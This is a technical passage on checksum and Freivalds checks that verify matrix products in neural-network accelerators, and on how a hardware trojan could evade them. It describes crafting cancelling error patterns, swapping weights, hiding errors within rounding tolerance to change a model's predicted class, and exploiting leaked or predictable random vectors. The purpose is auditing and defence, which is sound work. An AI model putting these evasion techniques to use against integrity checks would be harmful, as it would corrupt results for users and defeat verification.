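Changing the 13 to 29 and the row's carried sum from 33 to 49 was enough to pass the row check. Passing the two-sided check also requires changing the third column's carried sum from 26 to 42 and the grand total in the corner from 72 to 88. These four changes match Huang and Abraham's minimum distance, which counts the checksums as entries. If the checker never examines the corner, three changes are enough.

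A trojan can make some changes without knowing w. If the carried sums pass through the accelerator as an extra column, it can double an entire row, including the carried sum, and the row check will pass for any check vector. It can also swap two complete rows, which passes the row check and leaves the plain column sums unchanged. In a batch of inputs, this swap gives two users each other's results. Position-weighted column sums would catch the swap unless the trojan adjusts them too.

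Boley and colleagues allow for errors in the check values by appending d extra numbers to each row, chosen so that all d weighted sums are zero. The checker treats these numbers like the rest of the row, so any d errors among them or the data fail the check. But d + 1 coordinated changes can pass, so the method helps against accidental errors but only slightly hinders an attacker.

Check bits for stored weights are vulnerable to the same kind of joint change. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, object that anyone who has a network's weights can read the check bits that earlier schemes hide in them.

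### Replaced weights

Changing the operands before the multiplication can have the same effect as changing both the result and its checksum. Suppose a trojan replaces the weight matrix B with B′ before the accelerator computes any sums. The accelerator returns AB′ and compares (AB′)w with A(B′w). These are equal for every w, so the replacement goes undetected no matter which check vectors are used, or how many. The damage may be extensive because a single wrong entry in B affects a whole column of the product, as Shi and colleagues note.

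If the check instead uses stored sums of the original weights, it compares (AB′)w with A(Bw). The two sides differ by ADw, where D = B′ − B is the change to the weights. The attacker can keep this difference at zero for all possible activations A only by choosing D so that Dw = 0. If w is all ones, each row of weights must keep its original sum.

Stored sums exposed the earlier change to the middle row of B, from 1, 0, 2 to 1, 5, 2. Changing the row to 1, 5, −3 instead keeps its sum at 3:

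```
product with replaced weights     stored row sums predict

  4  11  -3                          12
 15  10   8                          33
 17   9   1                          27
```

Six of the nine results are wrong, but every row passes. Checking the columns does not help if the accelerator multiplies the column sums of A by the replaced weights B′, because both sides of that comparison again use B′. For instance, the second column now adds up to 30 instead of 10, and its carried sum is also 30.

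Stored sums therefore restrict the attacker only slightly, since for a 4096×4096 weight matrix they impose 4,096 constraints and leave 99.98% of the dimensions open. A weight-swapping attack such as the one by Warnecke and colleagues could offset each change with an opposite change to a weight in the same row that feeds a different output. This would roughly double the number of altered weights. It might also make the attack harder to design, because the offsets must fit in the range of an 8-bit number and should not degrade the network's ordinary answers, but nobody appears to have tested how much harder.

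The check protects an operand only if that operand's sums come from a trusted copy. *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* states that its version with input checksums alone does not protect the filters (the weights of a convolutional network) in storage or in transit. *Efficient Soft-Error Detection for Low-precision Deep Learning Recommendation Models* instead encodes only the weights, because they take up more memory and stay there longer, and accepts that memory errors in the activations go undetected. Leaving one operand unprotected is reasonable against stray bit flips, but an attacker who reads the design will target that operand.

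### How to audit a check

An auditor can find a check's accepted errors by writing down what it compares and solving the resulting equations.

1. List every comparison that the checker makes. For each number in it, record which wires carry it, which hardware computes it and whether it comes from a trusted copy. Note any modulus or tolerance.
2. Treat everything that the trojan could change as an unknown: entries of the product, carried sums, weights and activations. Leave out a carried sum only if hardware beyond the trojan's reach computes and stores it.
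3. Write each comparison as an equation in these unknowns. For replaced weights, require it to hold whatever the activations are.
4. Solve the equations for a small matrix, using integers or exact fractions so that rounding does not distort the count. The dimension of the accepted space is the number of unknowns minus the number of independent equations.
5. Construct errors from this space at full size, add them to correct results and run the real checker on them. Run it on random errors as well.

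For a two-sided check of a 4×4 product with trustworthy carried sums, step 4 should give sixteen unknowns, eight equations, seven of them independent, and nine free dimensions. If the adversary can also alter the carried sums, they add unknowns and the solution space grows. The auditor should look for solutions that alter a single value, since these usually point to an entry that the check does not cover.

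At full size there is no need to solve a system with millions of unknowns. For the all-ones check, the construction from the beginning of this section takes a few lines of Python:

```
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng()
m, n = 4096, 4096
E = np.zeros((m, n), dtype=np.int64)
E[:-1, :-1] = rng.integers(-9, 10, size=(m - 1, n - 1))
E[:, -1] = -E.sum(axis=1)      # make each row sum to zero
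E[-1, :] = -E[:-1, :].sum(axis=0)   # then each column
```

With integer matrices, every error made this way should pass. If one fails, either the checker makes a comparison that is missing from the list or the test has changed something else, for example by exceeding the range of the number format. These errors alter almost every entry, so the auditor should also try the small patterns, which are closer to what a compact trojan would produce. These are rectangles, the pattern (δ, −2δ, δ) along a row, exchanged rows, and single errors with matching changes to the carried sums.

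Random errors and errors chosen to evade the check need separate detection rates. Random errors show whether the check is working and how well it handles accidents. A combined rate can hide a failure on chosen errors, because a check that catches 999 random errors and misses the only chosen one still detects 99.9% of errors overall. If the check vector is secret, the person choosing the errors must not see it, because a real attacker wouldn't.

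Running the chosen errors through the rest of the network also helps, because a rectangle of small changes in an early layer may not affect the answer, while the same four changes in the last layer can switch the answers for two inputs. For the last layer, the auditor can find the gap between each input's two highest scores and set δ just above half the larger gap.

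## Errors small enough to pass as rounding

The condition Ew = 0 describes the accepted errors only if arithmetic is exact. Most large networks compute in floating point, which rounds almost every result, so the two sides of a row check rarely agree exactly, even on healthy hardware. The checker therefore accepts any mismatch up to a tolerance, and an attacker can hide errors within that tolerance.

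Bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used for neural networks, shows how rounding causes the mismatch. It has only seven bits for the mantissa, which holds a number's digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and then 256 + 2 = 258.

A row check adds up the same products in two different orders, so the two results have different rounding errors. For Cw, the accelerator finishes each entry of C before the rows are added up. For A(Bw), the checker adds up the rows of B and then multiplies by A.

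### Setting the tolerance

The traditional tolerance comes from a worst-case bound on rounding error. Each entry of C is a sum of K products, where K is the number of columns of A. Each operation has a relative error of at most u, the unit roundoff, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻⁸ for bfloat16. If all K errors have the same sign, they add up to a relative error of about Ku. In the version Ma and colleagues used, the check fails if the mismatch in any row exceeds Ku‖A‖‖B‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and ‖B‖ is the same for B.

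The proof behind this bound requires Ku to be at most 0.01. For K = 4096, Ma and colleagues calculate Ku as 0.0005 at 32-bit precision but 32 at bfloat16, where the formula becomes meaningless. (They take u to be the full gap between neighbouring numbers. With the usual half gap, the bfloat16 value is 16.) No row sum can exceed ‖A‖‖B‖, so a tolerance of 16 or 32 times that product would accept an accelerator that returned only zeros. Yet when they ran the check at bfloat16, it raised false alarms. They took this as a sign that the bound fails, but such a loose tolerance should never raise an alarm, so their checking arithmetic may have had a separate problem.

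The bound also describes modern chips poorly because it assumes that every step rounds to the low-precision format. Gao and colleagues explain that accelerators usually multiply bfloat16 inputs but keep the running total in 32 bits, and round to bfloat16 once at the end. On the chips they measured, the relative mismatch at bfloat16 stayed at about 2u regardless of matrix size.

Their method, V-ABFT, estimates the mismatch from the spread of the data. It reads the maximum, minimum and mean of each row and uses (max − mean)(mean − min) as an upper estimate of the variance. It then treats the rounding errors as partly random, so that many of them offset each other. If the rows average out to about zero, the tolerance for one row of C is roughly

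e · 2.5 · √N · σ_A · √(σ₁² + … + σ_K²)

where N is the number of columns of C, σ_A is the spread of the row of A, σ₁ to σ_K are the spreads of the rows of B, and e is the largest relative mismatch measured on that type of chip, 0.008 for bfloat16. Further terms cover rows with other averages. The method raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each configuration. Its bfloat16 tolerances were still 48 to 158 times the actual mismatch, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for an older statistical method.

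Khosla measured the mismatch directly on one Nvidia T4 GPU, using 20,000 correct products of 4096×4096 bfloat16 matrices with random entries between −1 and 1. This gave about 80 million row mismatches, and Khosla divided each by the total size of the products that went into the row. The target was one false alarm per million matrix products. Any of the 4,096 rows can raise the alarm, so a single row may do so only about once in four billion times, which is too rare to observe in 80 million rows. Khosla therefore fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest 1% of the mismatches and extended it to the required rate. A second fit to the largest 0.1% gave a tolerance 6% higher. The calculation assumes that rows exceed the tolerance independently, which the data supported for the largest 1% but could not confirm for more extreme mismatches.

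These methods disagree enormously. In a product like Khosla's, a typical entry of C has a size of about 21, and the formulas give the following tolerances:

| Method | Format | Largest accepted mismatch in a row | Relative to a typical entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 32-bit | about 2,000 | 100 times |
| Worst-case bound | bfloat16 | about 130 million | meaningless |
| Variance estimate (Gao and colleagues) | bfloat16 | about 140 | 6 times |
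| Measurement (Khosla) | bfloat16 | about 13 | 0.6 times |

The worst-case bound is valid at 32 bits, yet it accepts mismatches about 150 times larger than the measured tolerance does at bfloat16. But the measured tolerance applies only to the chip, software and kind of data used to measure it. Khosla warns against using the figure on other hardware, and a real network's activations are not uniformly distributed random numbers.

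Checking the 32-bit totals before the final rounding also helps. Gao and colleagues find that this can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller. But those totals exist only inside the multiplier, so using them against a trojan requires either putting the checker on the suspect chip or having the chip send out twice as much data for each result.

A checker that calculates its tolerance from the data must do so on trusted hardware, because a trojan that raises a row's recorded maximum also raises the tolerance. Overflow can also defeat a good tolerance. A corrupted exponent can make the mismatch infinite or undefined, and the test "is it greater than the tolerance?" can then return false, so the checker accepts the row. Khosla's analysis code had this bug, which understated some detection rates by up to 14 percentage points. A safe checker accepts a row only if the mismatch is finite and within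 the tolerance.

### What the tolerance hides by accident

Khosla flipped bits in finished products to see what the measured tolerance would miss. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent, or 76%, short of the 90% goal set before the experiment. Even an exponent flip can cause an error too small for the check to detect, such as turning an entry of 10 into almost zero, which changes the row sum by only 10.

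Flips in the mantissa change an entry much less. Flipping one of the upper four mantissa bits changed an entry by roughly 3 to 49%, and the check caught 10 of 200 such single flips. Flipping one of the lowest three bits changed it by 0.4 to 3%, and the check caught none of 600 samples, even those with four flips at once.

Between K = 512 and K = 8192, the detection rate for single sign flips stayed between 73 and 81% with no clear trend, although Khosla had expected longer sums to hide errors better. The rounding noise and the entries of C both grow with the square root of K, so a flipped sign is equally easy to detect at any length.

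Gao and colleagues also found that detection depended on which bit flipped. With their tolerance, the check caught every flip in the top four exponent bits, but at most 20% of flips in the lowest exponent bit. Flips in the middle exponent bits were harder to detect in larger matrices. For one type of data, the detection rate for the third-lowest exponent bit fell from 73% to zero when the product grew to 4096×4096.

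Ma and colleagues tested a checksum on errors from real defects. They trained an eight-layer model with a row check on every linear layer, in both the forward and backward passes. The check raised frequent alarms on only one of fifteen faulty machines.

Errors smaller than the tolerance are one possible reason, and a plausible one, since the tolerance can be 100 times a typical entry. Ma and colleagues suggest two others. The extra checking may have reduced the load on the chips, and these faults appear less often under a lighter load. Alternatively, the corruption may have happened outside the matrix products. The machine that the check flagged most often had shown hardly any corruption in earlier bfloat16 tests, so the two experiments may not have triggered the same faults. The trial is good evidence against the worst-case tolerance, but it cannot show how many errors a tighter one would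 have caught.

All these detection rates are averages over random errors. The check catches exponent flips because most of them cause large errors, but an attacker can choose the size of every error.

### Errors chosen to fit

An attacker who knows the check vector hardly needs the tolerance, because errors that cancel can be any size. The tolerance matters more when the check vector is secret. Suppose w consists of +1s and −1s in a secret order. The attacker can no longer make errors cancel reliably, but an error of 7 in a single entry shifts that row's mismatch by exactly 7 whatever the signs are. With a tolerance of 13, the mismatch usually stays within the limit. Repeating the check with new secret vectors adds little, because the error shifts the mismatch by only 7 each time.

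The attacker has to leave room for the existing rounding error. In Khosla's clean products, the mismatch was typically about 1.5 and exceeded 6 in fewer than 1% of rows. Only half of those larger mismatches would have the same sign as the attacker's error. Adding 7 to one entry should therefore raise an alarm in fewer than one attempt in 200.

An error of 7 is a third of a typical entry, which in the last layer can be enough to change the predicted class. If a row of this random product held the scores for 4,096 classes, the gap between the two highest would average about 6, so adding 7 to the second-highest would usually make it the highest. The gap in a trained classifier is often larger, and the attack would then work only on inputs where the top two scores were close. With the variance-based tolerance of about 140, however, the attacker could give almost any class the highest score, since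 the highest of 4,096 such scores is typically about 75.

The attacker does best by putting the whole error into one entry. Spreading a total of 13 evenly over 4,096 entries changes each one by only 0.003, far less than the 0.06 by which bfloat16 can already round a value near 21. A defender can limit the error in any single entry by checking smaller blocks. Rounding noise grows with the square root of the number of entries in the sum, so separate checks on blocks of 256 columns would need a tolerance of only about 3. The attacker could still add an error of that size to each of the sixteen blocks, but could not change any single entry by more. This defense requires sixteen times as many checksums.

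An attacker can also make a small change in every layer, choosing the changes so that they all favour the same answer. Accidental errors tend to offset each other. If 64 layers had equal influence on the output, accidental errors would add up to about eight times the effect of one layer, while the attacker's changes would add up to 64 times that effect.

In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes can alter a network's answer. TAO is a protocol for checking networks that someone else runs. A challenger repeats the computation and compares the result of each operation, such as a matrix product, entry by entry and within a tolerance. The simulated attacker knew the network, the input and every tolerance. The attacker calculated how each intermediate value affected the gap between the network's answer and a chosen target, shifted all the values to narrow that gap, and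 reduced any shift that exceeded its tolerance. These steps were repeated until the network gave the target answer or progress stopped.

Yao and colleagues sorted the targets into five groups by how close they were to winning at the start. These are the success rates in the most vulnerable group:

| Tolerance | BERT-large (text classifier) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) | Qwen3-8B (language model) |
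|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Measured across four types of GPU | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Small errors can change an answer if the tolerance is loose enough. Like V-ABFT, the probabilistic bound assumes that rounding errors partly offset each other. For the two language networks, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones. Under the measured tolerances, the attacker closed only about 4% of the gap on Qwen3-8B. Even after Yao and colleagues tripled these tolerances, no attack succeeded, and the attacker closed about 10% of the gap.

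These rates do not carry over to a row check. TAO limits the error in each entry separately, whereas a row check limits only the sum, so one entry can use up the whole tolerance. The tests also used 32-bit arithmetic, which has much smaller rounding errors than bfloat16 and so gives an attacker less room to hide changes. A hardware trojan would struggle to carry out this attack, because the attacker in the test repeatedly ran calculations through the whole network for each input, which is far beyond the capacity of a small hidden circuit. A trojan would more likely add a fixed error that favours one answer, which should work less often.

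### Removing the tolerance, and what it costs

With integer arithmetic, the checker can set the tolerance to zero and reject a mismatch of 1, because integers add up to the same total in any order. A network that already multiplies 8-bit integers loses no further accuracy this way. Errors that cancel under a known check vector still pass, but a checker using a secret vector no longer has to accept small errors.

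Some designs deliberately give up this advantage. Khosla describes two that check integer products but ignore mismatches too small to harm the network's accuracy. This avoids needless recomputation after accidental faults, but it again lets an attacker introduce small errors undetected.

Checks that rely on secret random numbers often use a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime p. Arithmetic there is exact, but because the checks work modulo p, they miss any error that is a multiple of p. The designer therefore has to keep every correct result in a range smaller than p, and the checker has to reject results outside that range.

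Most networks use floating point, and converting them to integers loses some precision. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), an early system for checking an untrusted GPU's work, multiplies each weight and input by 256 and rounds to the nearest integer. The numbers 0.30 and 1.70 become 77 and 435, whose product is 33,495. Dividing by 256² gives 0.5111 instead of 0.51. With this scaling, all values in the tested networks stayed below 2²⁴, so the system could use the prime 2²⁴ − 3. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, fell by less than 0.5%.

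*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) converted only a language model's matrix-vector products to integers, in a 31-bit field, and reported the loss of accuracy as a change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of text, perplexity changed by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and by 0.2% for Llama 4.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) measured a much larger loss on the same collection. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had a perplexity of 5.580, 8.3% higher than the bfloat16 original's 5.151. Its most likely next word or word fragment matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Its score fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K.

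The difference between the two systems comes largely from how much of the network they convert. Maverick returns to floating point after each product and chooses a new scale for the next one, so rounding to integers affects only the products. This works because a trusted client carries out the steps in between. Sable proves the entire computation, so it needs an exact integer version of every step, including normalisation and the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights.

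Sable's matrix products take 8-bit inputs, which account for part of the loss. Solberg found that using 12 bits for the queries and keys in the attention layers removed 37% of the loss, though the proof system cannot yet handle that version. Calculating the softmax in floating point did not help. Two common 8-bit formats raised the same model's perplexity by only 0.7% and 1.6%, so 8-bit inputs alone do not explain the whole loss.

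These figures cannot be ranked against each other because they use different measures and come from different models. Slalom's figure counts correctly labelled images. A percentage change in perplexity is not a percentage of wrong answers; Sable's perplexity changed by 8.3%, while its MMLU score fell by 1.4 points. Maverick's figures are the closest guide for a check that covers only the matrix products and leaves the other steps to trusted hardware.

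## Checking with a secret random vector

An attacker who knows the check vector w can choose an error matrix E with Ew = 0 before the chip is built. If the checker draws w at random after the accelerator has returned its result, the attacker must choose E without knowing w. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this check in *Probabilistic machines can use less running time* in 1977, seven years before Huang and Abraham's checksum.

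As in the row check, the checker multiplies B by a vector r, multiplies A by the result, and compares A(Br) with Cr row by row. With r set to all ones, this is the classical one-sided checksum. The secret random check differs in who knows r and when they learn it. Freivalds wanted to show that a machine using random numbers can verify a product faster than it can recompute one, but his bound holds for every wrong product, including one an adversary designed.

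### Why a wrong product rarely passes

Suppose the error matrix E is not zero. Then some row of E has a nonzero entry, say eⱼ in column j. The check passes only if that row satisfies

e₁r₁ + e₂r₂ + … + eₙrₙ = 0.

Once the checker has drawn every entry of r except rⱼ, the other terms add up to some number t, and the equation becomes eⱼrⱼ = −t. Exactly one value of rⱼ solves it, because eⱼ is nonzero and a field allows division by any nonzero number. If the checker draws each entry uniformly from a set S of field elements, rⱼ takes that value with probability at most 1/|S|. A wrong product must pass in this row to pass the whole check, so it passes with probability at most 1/|S|. With k independent vectors, the bound is 1/|S|ᵏ.

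The proof's only assumption about E is that it was chosen without knowledge of r. The bound is therefore a soundness error, the highest probability that any wrong result passes, whatever the adversary does. Freivalds used vectors of zeros and ones, which gives a soundness error of 1/2 per vector. If S is the whole field of integers modulo a prime p, the soundness error is 1/p. That is about 1 in 17 million for Slalom's prime, 2²⁴ − 3, and about 1 in 2 billion for the 31-bit field that Merbaum and colleagues use.

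The rectangle of errors that passed all six classical sums shows the difference. It turned the first two rows of the 3×3 product from 4, 1, 7 and 15, 5, 13 into 9, 1, 2 and 10, 5, 18. Take p = 31, which is larger than any entry, and suppose the checker draws r = (3, 20, 11):

```
all values modulo 31

Br                     28   25   12
A(Br)                  16    9   11
correct product × r    16    9   11
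wrong product × r       7   18   11
```

The first two rows disagree, so the check fails. The error in the first row is 5, 0, −5, which contributes 5(r₁ − r₃). This is zero only if r₁ = r₃, which holds for 961 of the 29,791 possible vectors (1 in 31), including the all-ones vector.

A more elaborate pattern would not help the attacker. When r is uniform over the whole field, E passes with probability (1/p)^rank(E), where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. A single wrong entry has rank 1, and so does the rectangle, because its second row is the negative of its first. Both therefore pass with probability 1/p, the maximum for any nonzero error. *Secure Private and Adaptive Matrix Multiplication Beyond the Singleton Bound* (Hofmeister, Bitar and colleagues, 2021) applies the check to products split among untrusted workers, and in its simulations the check also missed rank-1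 errors most often.

The attacker can still try many times. If a trojan corrupts a million products and the checker tests each in a 31-bit field, the chance that any goes undetected is at most 0.05%. Nearly every attempt raises an alarm, and because exact arithmetic causes no false alarms on healthy hardware, an operator can reasonably stop the machine at the first alarm.

The bound depends on doing the arithmetic in a field. 32-bit machine integers wrap around at 2³², so an error of 2³¹ in one entry vanishes whenever rⱼ is even. Drawing each entry of r from all 2³² values therefore gives a soundness error of at least 1/2. Random vectors of zeros and ones still achieve 1/2, because changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the sum by eⱼ, which is not zero. Random signs fail completely, because two errors of 2³¹ in the same row cancel whatever the signs are.

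### The order of the steps

The guarantee requires the checker to do things in this order:

1. Fix the operands. The checker keeps its own trusted copies of A and B, or a way to confirm that the copies it reads later are the same.
2. Receive C and freeze it, so that nothing outside the trusted checker can alter it without detection.
3. Draw r.
4. Compute Br, A(Br) and Cr, and compare the last two.
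5. Pass on only the frozen C.

A published hash of the weights alone is not enough for the first step. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, points out that an auditor who has only a commitment to secret weights cannot multiply those weights by a random vector. The auditor needs the weights, an authenticated way to open the commitment, or a different kind of proof.

In the fourth step, the trusted checker has to do the arithmetic itself, because an accelerator asked for A(Br) and Cr could return the same vector for both. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) works through a case in which a verifier asks for all three vector products in each round, and an exact checker recomputes each one before accepting.

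If the trojan sees r before C is frozen, it can build an error that passes the check. For example, if r = (3, 20, 11), the trojan can add 11 to the first entry of a row of the product and subtract 3 from the third, so that the row becomes 15, 1, 4 instead of 4, 1, 7. The weighted sum changes by 3·11 − 11·3 = 0, and the check passes. The trojan needs only two entries of r, even if r has 4,096. If r contains only zeros and ones, one leaked zero is enough, because the check ignores that column. Drawing r early is safe if it stays completely hidden, so a vector can be stored and reused, but freezing C first removes the need to rely on that secrecy.

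Hiding r achieves little if the seed is predictable. The seed is the short starting number that software usually expands into as many random-looking numbers as it needs. A trojan that contains the same generator and can guess the seed, perhaps because the seed is a counter or the time of day, can compute r.

A short seed is weak even when the attacker cannot guess it. A row with n entries can satisfy n − 1 linear equations and still be nonzero, so an attacker can prepare one error row that passes the check for any n − 1 vectors they choose. A 16-bit seed gives only 65,536 possible vectors. For n = 4,096, a single error prepared before manufacture passes for 4,095 of them, or 6.2%, however large the field is. Drawing three vectors from the same seed lowers this only to 2.1%, because the error must now satisfy three equations for every seed it covers. A 128-bit seed and a cryptographic generator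 make the problem negligible.

By the same argument, the check can work with a single random number. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) presents a variant that draws a random r and uses its powers, 1, r, r² and so on, as the vector. A wrong row then defines a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, which has at most n − 1 roots, so the soundness error is (n − 1)/|S|. With a 31-bit field and n = 4,096, this is about 1 in 524,000, and no other list of |S| vectors could give a lower error. The variant saves 16 kilobytes of random numbers per vector.

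A fast check without randomness would need no secret. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) reported that nobody had found a deterministic check of comparable speed. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) still sought to reduce or remove the random bits.

**If C can change after the check**, passing the check doesn't show that the next layer uses the correct product. Suppose the checker reads C from shared memory and approves it, and the next layer then reads C from the same memory. A trojan in the memory controller can return the correct product to the checker and a different matrix to the next layer. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack, and using more vectors or a larger field would not prevent it.

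### A check with frozen operands

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes a design that follows this order closely. Two servers jointly run a neural network on data that they hold only in split form. Each server has a small trusted module beside its GPU's cache. The GPU does the matrix arithmetic, and the module is designed on the assumption that the GPU, its driver and the operating system may all be hostile.

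When the module needs to use a matrix product from the GPU directly, it can run a Freivalds check. It first confirms that hashes of A and B match its own records and that every number is in the permitted range. It then copies C into protected storage, or writes it to external memory in encrypted pages that reveal any later change. A 4096×4096 product with 8-byte entries takes up 134 megabytes, so encrypted pages would be the realistic choice.

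Once C is frozen, the module derives r from a secret key and a label that includes the hash of C, so it cannot generate r before it has C. If the comparison fails, the module ends the session and refuses further attempts with the same material. If the comparison succeeds, later steps read only the frozen bytes.

The field has p = 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, and the check uses three vectors by default, which gives a soundness error below 2⁻¹⁸². Xue and colleagues prove this bound as above and explain why it needs both precautions. An attacker could choose C after seeing r if C were not frozen first, and the module could verify one product and then use another if there were no fixed record of the operands. They also reject two shortcuts, because neither a hash of C reported by the untrusted host nor a signal that a memory transfer has finished freezes C.

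The check is optional in the design, and Xue and colleagues disabled it in every configuration they evaluated. Their software reference model also omits it. The paper is good evidence for the logic of the procedure, but its speed and energy figures do not include the check's overhead.

### What a secret check costs

For n × n matrices, the three matrix-vector products take 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the matrix product itself. At n = 4,096, checking with one vector therefore takes about 0.07% as many multiplications as computing the product. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* describes a running time of roughly n² as essentially the best possible. A checker cannot detect an error in an entry of C that it never reads.

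The saving depends on the shapes of the matrices. If A is m×k and B is k×n, the check takes kn + mk + mn multiplications instead of mkn, a ratio of 1/m + 1/k + 1/n. With 16 rows of activations and a 4096×4096 weight matrix, the check takes 6.3% as many multiplications as the product. With one row, it takes slightly more than computing the product again. Merbaum and colleagues make the same point about multiplying a matrix by a single vector, which is what a language model does when it generates text for one user at a time. Most of the multiplications are then in computing Br, which the checker can do in advance if the weights stay fixed.

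Vectors of zeros and ones are simpler, but the checker needs 31 of them to match one vector from a 31-bit field:

| | 31 vectors of zeros and ones | One vector from a 31-bit field |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness error | 1 in 2.1 billion | about 1 in 2.1 billion |
| Multiplications | 31n² | 3n² |
| Additions | about 62n² | 3n² |
| Multiplications as a share of the product's, n = 4,096 | 0.76% | 0.07% |
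| Arithmetic | ordinary 32-bit integers | 64-bit products, reduced modulo p |

Multiplying by zero or one only selects which entries to add, so only the product with A requires actual multiplications. The operations also take less compute than field arithmetic, which narrows the tenfold gap. On a chip with fast 32-bit integer units and no good way to reduce modulo a prime, zeros and ones may be the practical choice.

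Counting multiplications understates how long the check takes in either case because the checker has to read all three matrices. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) state in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* that an Nvidia H20 GPU can perform over 145 trillion operations and move up to 4 terabytes of data to and from memory per second. At those rates, a 4096×4096 product takes about 0.95 milliseconds. The check's arithmetic would take 0.0007 milliseconds, or 0.07% of that time, but reading three bfloat16 matrices takes 0.025 milliseconds, or 2.7%.

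The imbalance arises because a matrix multiplication uses each matrix entry it loads thousands of times, whereas a matrix-vector product uses each entry once. A separate checker is slower still. According to Chen and colleagues, modern server processors read memory at up to 0.5 terabytes per second. At that speed, reading the same matrices takes 0.2 milliseconds, or 21% of the GPU's time for the product, excluding the time to move the matrices from the GPU to the processor.

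Since reading the matrices takes most of the time, a checker that uses several vectors should make them the columns of a matrix R and compare A(BR) with CR, so that it reads each matrix only once. Xue and colleagues warn that for small matrices, this reading can make the check slower than computing the product in the trusted module.

### Secret vectors in floating point

In floating point, the check keeps its tolerance, and the secret vector only determines how a given error shows up in the mismatch.

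Let each entry of r be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Ignoring rounding, the mismatch in a row is g = e₁r₁ + … + eₙrₙ. Its average is zero because each rⱼ averages zero. Its variance is the average of g², which consists of squares eⱼ²rⱼ² and cross terms eᵢeⱼrᵢrⱼ. The squares equal eⱼ², since rⱼ² is always 1. The cross terms average zero because the signs are independent. So

variance of g = e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ².

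The typical mismatch is the norm of the error row, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Errors can no longer reliably cancel, because squares are never negative. Adding 100 to one entry in a row and subtracting 100 from another leaves the row's all-ones checksum unchanged but gives the error row a norm of about 141.

The mismatch can be zero even when its variance is large. In this example, the mismatch is ±200 if the two signs differ and zero if they are the same. The error therefore passes half the time, and would even if the two changes were a million each. Checking with twenty sign vectors reduces the chance that it passes to about one in a million.

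Drawing the entries from a normal (Gaussian) distribution removes these exact cancellations. Ji and colleagues proposed this variant and proved that in exact arithmetic, a wrong product passes with probability zero. The derivation of the variance needs only independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, so it also holds here. The mismatch itself is now normally distributed, and with tolerance τ and row norm σ, the row passes with probability

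2Φ(τ/σ) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. If σ is much larger than τ, this is about 0.8·τ/σ. Ji and colleagues use the row with the largest norm as a bound for the whole matrix, since every row has to pass.

| Norm of the error row | Passes one vector | Passes six vectors | Passes twenty vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tolerance | 95% | 76% | 39% |
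| Equal to the tolerance | 68% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Twice the tolerance | 38% | 0.3% | 1 in 200 million |
| Ten times the tolerance | 8% | 1 in 4 million | about 1 in 10²² |

A pass therefore puts a probable upper limit on the error. After six passes, the operator can be confident that no row error is larger than about ten times the tolerance. Twenty passes give the same confidence for errors of 1.6 times the tolerance. No number of passes shows that the error is zero, and an attacker who keeps the error far enough below the tolerance will escape detection.

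Gaussian vectors make small errors riskier for the attacker. With random signs, an error of 7 in one entry always shifts the mismatch by 7, which is within Khosla's measured tolerance of 13. With Gaussian entries, the shift is 7 times a random number, so it sometimes exceeds 13. If the tolerance stayed at 13, the error would pass a check with one vector 94% of the time, but would pass all twenty checks only 27% of the time. In practice the tolerance would have to rise a little, because each extra vector makes a false alarm from ordinary rounding more likely.

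In floating point, the powers of a single random number cannot replace a secret random vector. Ji and colleagues note that the higher powers quickly become too large or too small for the number format.

How the checker scales the mismatch also matters. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) uses Gaussian vectors to verify benchmark results. It divides the largest mismatch in any row by the largest entry of Cr and compares the ratio with a tolerance measured on the device. This works for a benchmark whose rows have values of similar size. In a neural network, one row with very large values would loosen the check for every other row, so an attacker could target the rows with small values. A separate tolerance for each row avoids this.

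Chen and colleagues chose a Gaussian check for the attention layers of language models, where the GPU's intermediate results are in floating point. Their trusted processor keeps the vector secret, and they set the tolerance using runs on an honest GPU.

### A correct product of the wrong operands

Like any row check, a Freivalds check accepts replaced operands if the checker also reads the replaced ones. The secret vector helps when the checker has a trusted copy of the weights.

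The check using stored all-ones sums did not detect the change of B's middle row from 1, 0, 2 to 1, 5, −3, because both rows sum to 3. With r = (3, 20, 11) and arithmetic modulo p = 31, multiplying the returned product by r gives 13, 23, 25. A checker that uses the original weights expects 16, 9, 11, so it rejects all three rows. When r is random and secret, any replacement that changes the product passes this check with probability at most 1/p. A checker that reads the replaced weights instead computes 13, 23, 25, which matches the returned product, so it accepts.

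The check also passes if a trojan altered the activations before either the accelerator or the checker received them, because the accelerator multiplies the altered activations correctly.

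## Reusing a secret when the weights stay fixed

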